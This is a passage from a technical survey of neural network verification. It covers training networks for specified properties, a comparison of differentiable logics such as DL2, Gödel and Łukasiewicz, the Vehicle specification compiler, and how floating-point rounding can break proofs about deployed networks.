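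Other properties were harder to train for. One required the probabilities for a blend of two pictures to be close to the same blend of the two pictures' probabilities. The share of MNIST cases that met it rose only from 18% to 42%. On the clothes data, 98.6% of cases met a Lipschitz condition, but accuracy fell from 92.8% to 81.1%. Each pass through the training data also took roughly ten times as long for properties that need a search.

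SpecRepair uses a verifier to close the gap between training and verification. SpecRepair first searches for counterexamples, retrains the network with a penalty on those it finds, and repeats until the search finds no more. It runs the verifier only after that, because the verifier is slow. If the verifier finds a counterexample that the search missed, retraining resumes.

### Training for a stable class

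Casadio and colleagues write that DL2 cannot train for classification robustness because arg max, which picks the winning class, is not differentiable. They therefore use strong classification robustness instead. The premise is true, but the conclusion does not follow, because the property can be stated without arg max. The class is $y$ exactly when every other class has a lower score:

$$\mathrm{class}(f(x)) = y \iff f_i(x) < f_y(x) \text{ for every } i \neq y.$$

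Fischer and colleagues use this translation themselves, in the part of DL2 that searches for inputs with a given class. Leaving aside ties, the loss is

$$\sum_{i \ne y} \max(f_i(x) - f_y(x),\, 0).$$

In the three-class version of the two-input network, the scores of A, B and C at (0.7, 0.5) are 0.2, 0 and 0.3. If A is the right class, the loss is $0 + 0.1 = 0.1$, and training can lower it by raising A's score or lowering C's.

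DL2 also trains networks to score "truck" higher than "dog" by a set amount for every picture of a car, even after small changes to the picture. The share of CIFAR-10 cases that met this condition rose from 50% to 99%, while accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points. The condition uses one comparison rather than nine, but the sum over nine classes has the same form.

The two conditions can give considerably different results. If the correct class has the highest probability, at 0.2, the loss for a stable class is zero, but strong classification robustness with the usual threshold of 0.52 gives a shortfall of 0.32.

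The same approach works for stability of the network's current answer. The training program computes the class at $x^*$, treats it as a constant $y$ for that step and uses the formula above, so it doesn't have to differentiate arg max.

### Differentiable logics

A differentiable logic is a set of rules, like those of DL2, for turning formulas into functions suitable for training. In *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023) put six such logics into a common framework to compare how much of ordinary logic each preserves.

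Four of the six are fuzzy logics, which give each formula a truth value between 0 (false) and 1 (true). Gödel logic translates "and" into the minimum of two truth values, product logic into their product, and Łukasiewicz logic into $\max(a + b - 1, 0)$. Yager logic generalises Łukasiewicz logic. The sixth, by Varnai and Dimarogonas, comes from signal temporal logic (STL). It uses signed values and translates "and" into a complicated weighted average. In *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (2024), standard robustness gets the STL value

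$$\delta - \|f(x) - f(x^*)\|_\infty,$$

which is positive if the output moves by less than δ.

| Property of the logic | DL2 | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Yager | Product | STL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "P and P" has the same value as "P" | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| The grouping of several "and"s does not matter | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Improving one part always improves "P and Q" | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |
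| "For all" can be split over "and" | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| A formula with the value "true" is true | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |

In DL2, writing a condition twice doubles its loss, so two specifications that mean the same thing can train different networks. Gödel logic does not have this problem, but it gives "P and Q" the lower of the two truth values. If P has the truth value 0.4 and Q has 0.7, then "P and Q" has 0.4, and improving Q changes nothing. In Łukasiewicz logic, the gradient can be zero for both conditions. If P and Q each have the truth value 0.2, then "P and Q" has 0, and it stays at 0 until the two values add up to more than 1.

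The row on "for all" concerns rewriting "every $x$ satisfies P and Q" as "every $x$ satisfies P, and every $x$ satisfies Q", which people do without thinking. The two sentences mean the same thing, but DL2 can assign them different losses. Suppose P fails by 0.1 only at the left end of an interval and Q fails by 0.1 only at the right end. DL2 assigns the first sentence a loss of 0.1, because no single point violates both conditions, and the second a loss of 0.2.

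A "no" in the last row of the table is the most serious, since it means that training can appear to succeed even though the property is false. Ślusarz and colleagues trace the failure of Łukasiewicz logic to its "if … then", which counts as fully true whenever the conclusion is at least as true as the condition. The problem is easier to see in its "or". If P and Q have truth values $a$ and $b$, "P or Q" has the value $\min(a + b, 1)$, so two false statements with truth values of 0.5 combine into one that is fully true. The STL logic fails because it has no specified value for "true". The natural candidate is infinity, but no comparison reaches it. For example, $3 \le 5$ has the value 2.

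Fuzzy logics can also undervalue true formulas. "Not $5 \le 3$" is true, but Ślusarz and colleagues calculate a truth value of 0.75 for $5 \le 3$ in Gödel logic and therefore 0.25 for its negation. (The formula in their table gives about 0.04 and 0.96 instead, so the negation's value is still below 1.) DL2 avoids the problem by rewriting the negation as $3 < 5$, which has a loss of 0.

None of the six logics has a "yes" in all of the first three rows. Varnai and Dimarogonas suggested that none can. Ślusarz and colleagues found that the original proof fails in their framework and left the question open, but a short argument supports the suggestion. Write $a * b$ for the value of "and". The first two rows give

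$$a * (a * b) = (a * a) * b = a * b.$$

If improving the second part always improves the result, two different second parts cannot give the same result. The second parts here are $a * b$ and $b$, so $a * b = b$. But then improving $a$ has no effect, which contradicts the third row. (The definition exempts parts whose value is exactly zero, but the argument works for negative values alone.)

It is less clear how much these differences matter in practice. Ślusarz and colleagues tested the logics on a small MNIST network, using random points instead of searching for the worst one, and call the tests preliminary.

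### Compiling the loss and the query from one text

A developer who writes the loss in Python and the query in VNN-LIB has to check manually whether both describe the same property. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues) compiles both from one specification, which removes the need for this check. The user can choose DL2 or one of the four fuzzy logics for the loss. Like DL2, the compiler separates the range of the variables from the condition on the network, so the range determines where the training program looks for violations.

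Daggitt and colleagues have also proved in Agda that the loss and the queries are logically equivalent "in some general sense". For Łukasiewicz logic this cannot be ordinary equivalence, since a false "or" can have the value "true". The result concerns what the two translations mean, not whether training succeeds. Daggitt and colleagues say that training with such a loss does not guarantee the property, and that how to guarantee it is an open problem.

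A network can also lose the property if it is retrained after verification. Vehicle therefore stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the network file, with the verifier's result. If someone changes the file, the hash no longer matches, and the larger Agda proof that relies on the result fails. Even when the hash matches, the same file can give different results on different machines.

### Rounding and the order of operations

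Most networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have 24 significant binary digits. The computer rounds the result of every addition and multiplication to the nearest such number, so $(a + b) + c$ and $a + (b + c)$ can differ, although they are equal for real numbers.

Usually the difference is tiny, but a network can magnify it. Let the score of A be the sum of three terms,

$$16{,}777{,}216 + x - 16{,}777{,}216,$$

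and let B have the constant score 0.5. The two large terms could come from hidden units that always output 1. Over the real numbers the score of A is $x$, so for every $x$ between 0.9 and 1 the answer is A, with a margin of at least 0.4. A verifier that reasons about real numbers will correctly prove this.

The large number is $2^{24}$. The next larger 32-bit floating-point number is $2^{24} + 2$, so a computer that adds from left to right rounds $2^{24} + x$ back to $2^{24}$. Subtracting $2^{24}$ leaves 0, and the network outputs B for every input in the range. On a computer that adds the two large terms first, the result is $x$ and the network outputs A. ONNX does not specify the order of addition, so both computers run the file correctly.

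Cordeiro and colleagues describe two lines of research that exploit such effects. Jia and Rinard developed an algorithm that starts from a proof over the real numbers and looks for an input on which the floating-point network violates the proved property. Its counterexamples show that the proofs do not carry over to the networks that people run. Zombori and colleagues showed that a designer can deliberately use rounding to defeat a proof. They built networks with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the designer can trigger and that anyone who ignores the limits of numerical precision cannot detect.

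Researchers have also reported counterexamples, for some benchmarks of the annual verification competition, that exist over the real numbers but not in the floating-point version of the same network. Retraining a network to remove such a counterexample repairs a fault that the deployed program does not have.

The order of operations is hard to control because processors add many terms in parallel and the program that runs the network may merge neighbouring layers to save time. The program may also choose among several algorithms for a convolution, and some researchers have seen this choice vary between runs on graphics processors. Functions such as the exponential add further errors because common mathematical libraries do not always round their results correctly.

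Cordeiro and colleagues cite accuracy differences of 2.9% when researchers repeated the same training on different platforms, and 6% across a whole image recognition pipeline. Neither figure measures how often rounding breaks a proved property, because the first compares networks from separate training runs and the second includes the effects of camera noise and image processing.

Compressed networks deviate further from the real-valued model. Some store their numbers in as few as 4 bits, which allows only 16 levels. In the two-input network, A leads by only 0.04 at (0.62, 0.58), the worst point of the ball with ε = 0.18 around (0.8, 0.4). If the deployed program first rounds both inputs to the nearest fifteenth, each becomes 9/15 and the two scores tie. The proof for the original network does not apply to the compressed one, because the compressed network computes a different function.

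### Remedies and their costs

Verifiers also calculate with floating-point numbers, so they can make rounding errors. Suppose A scores 2/3, B scores 0.67, and the verifier keeps two decimals. Rounding to the nearest value turns 2/3 into 0.67, and the verifier wrongly concludes that A scores at least as high as B. A verifier with sound rounding always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The lower bound for A is then 0.66, which is below B's score, so the false proof fails. Sound rounding also makes all bounds slightly looser, so the verifier can no longer prove some true properties with very small margins.

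Sound rounding in the verifier makes the proof correct for the network over the real numbers. To reach the deployed network, one also has to bound the errors of its arithmetic. For a sum of $n$ terms in 32-bit arithmetic, the error in any order is at most about

$$(n - 1) \cdot 2^{-24} \cdot (\text{sum of the absolute values of the terms}).$$

For 784 terms whose absolute values add up to 10, the bound is about 0.0005. For the three terms with the large numbers, it is about 4, ten times the margin of 0.4, so a verifier that included the bound would correctly reject the proof.

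Such a bound translates into a simple change of the specification. If every deployed score is within η of its real value, it suffices to prove

$$f_A(x) > f_B(x) + 2\eta$$

over the real numbers. Finding η takes care because later layers can amplify the errors of earlier ones. The formula for sums also assumes that the program adds the same terms in some order. Some fast algorithms for convolution calculate different intermediate values and need a bound of their own.

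In VNN-LIB 2.0, Roy and colleagues made it possible to declare the type of number, which makes clear what the verifier has to check. But the declaration does not specify the order of operations, and the verifier must still be able to reason about the declared type.

Integer arithmetic avoids much of this problem, because integer addition gives the same result in any order unless the numbers become too large for their format. Many compressed networks use 8-bit integers. Verifying them requires different methods, such as integer programming or solvers that work on individual bits. The leading verifiers for real-valued networks do not represent networks in these ways.

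The most direct remedy is to verify the deployed program, including its libraries. General software verifiers such as CBMC and ESBMC can account for a program's exact arithmetic, but Cordeiro and colleagues report that the size and complexity of neural network code make it hard to verify with these tools. Automated testing currently finds more errors in such code, but it cannot prove that none remain.

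A verifier can also produce a certificate, a detailed proof that a much simpler program checks. Marabou does this, but its original checker also uses floating-point numbers. Another checker, written in Imandra, a language for programs with proofs, calculates exactly but runs more slowly. Even an exact checker confirms only the statement about real numbers, so the error bound for the deployed program is still necessary.

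In their 2025 overview, Cordeiro and colleagues found no tool that covers the whole path from training to deployment. They say Vehicle supports training and input scaling but does not address the gap between the verified model and the running program. CAISAR partly addresses that gap but supports neither training nor input scaling.
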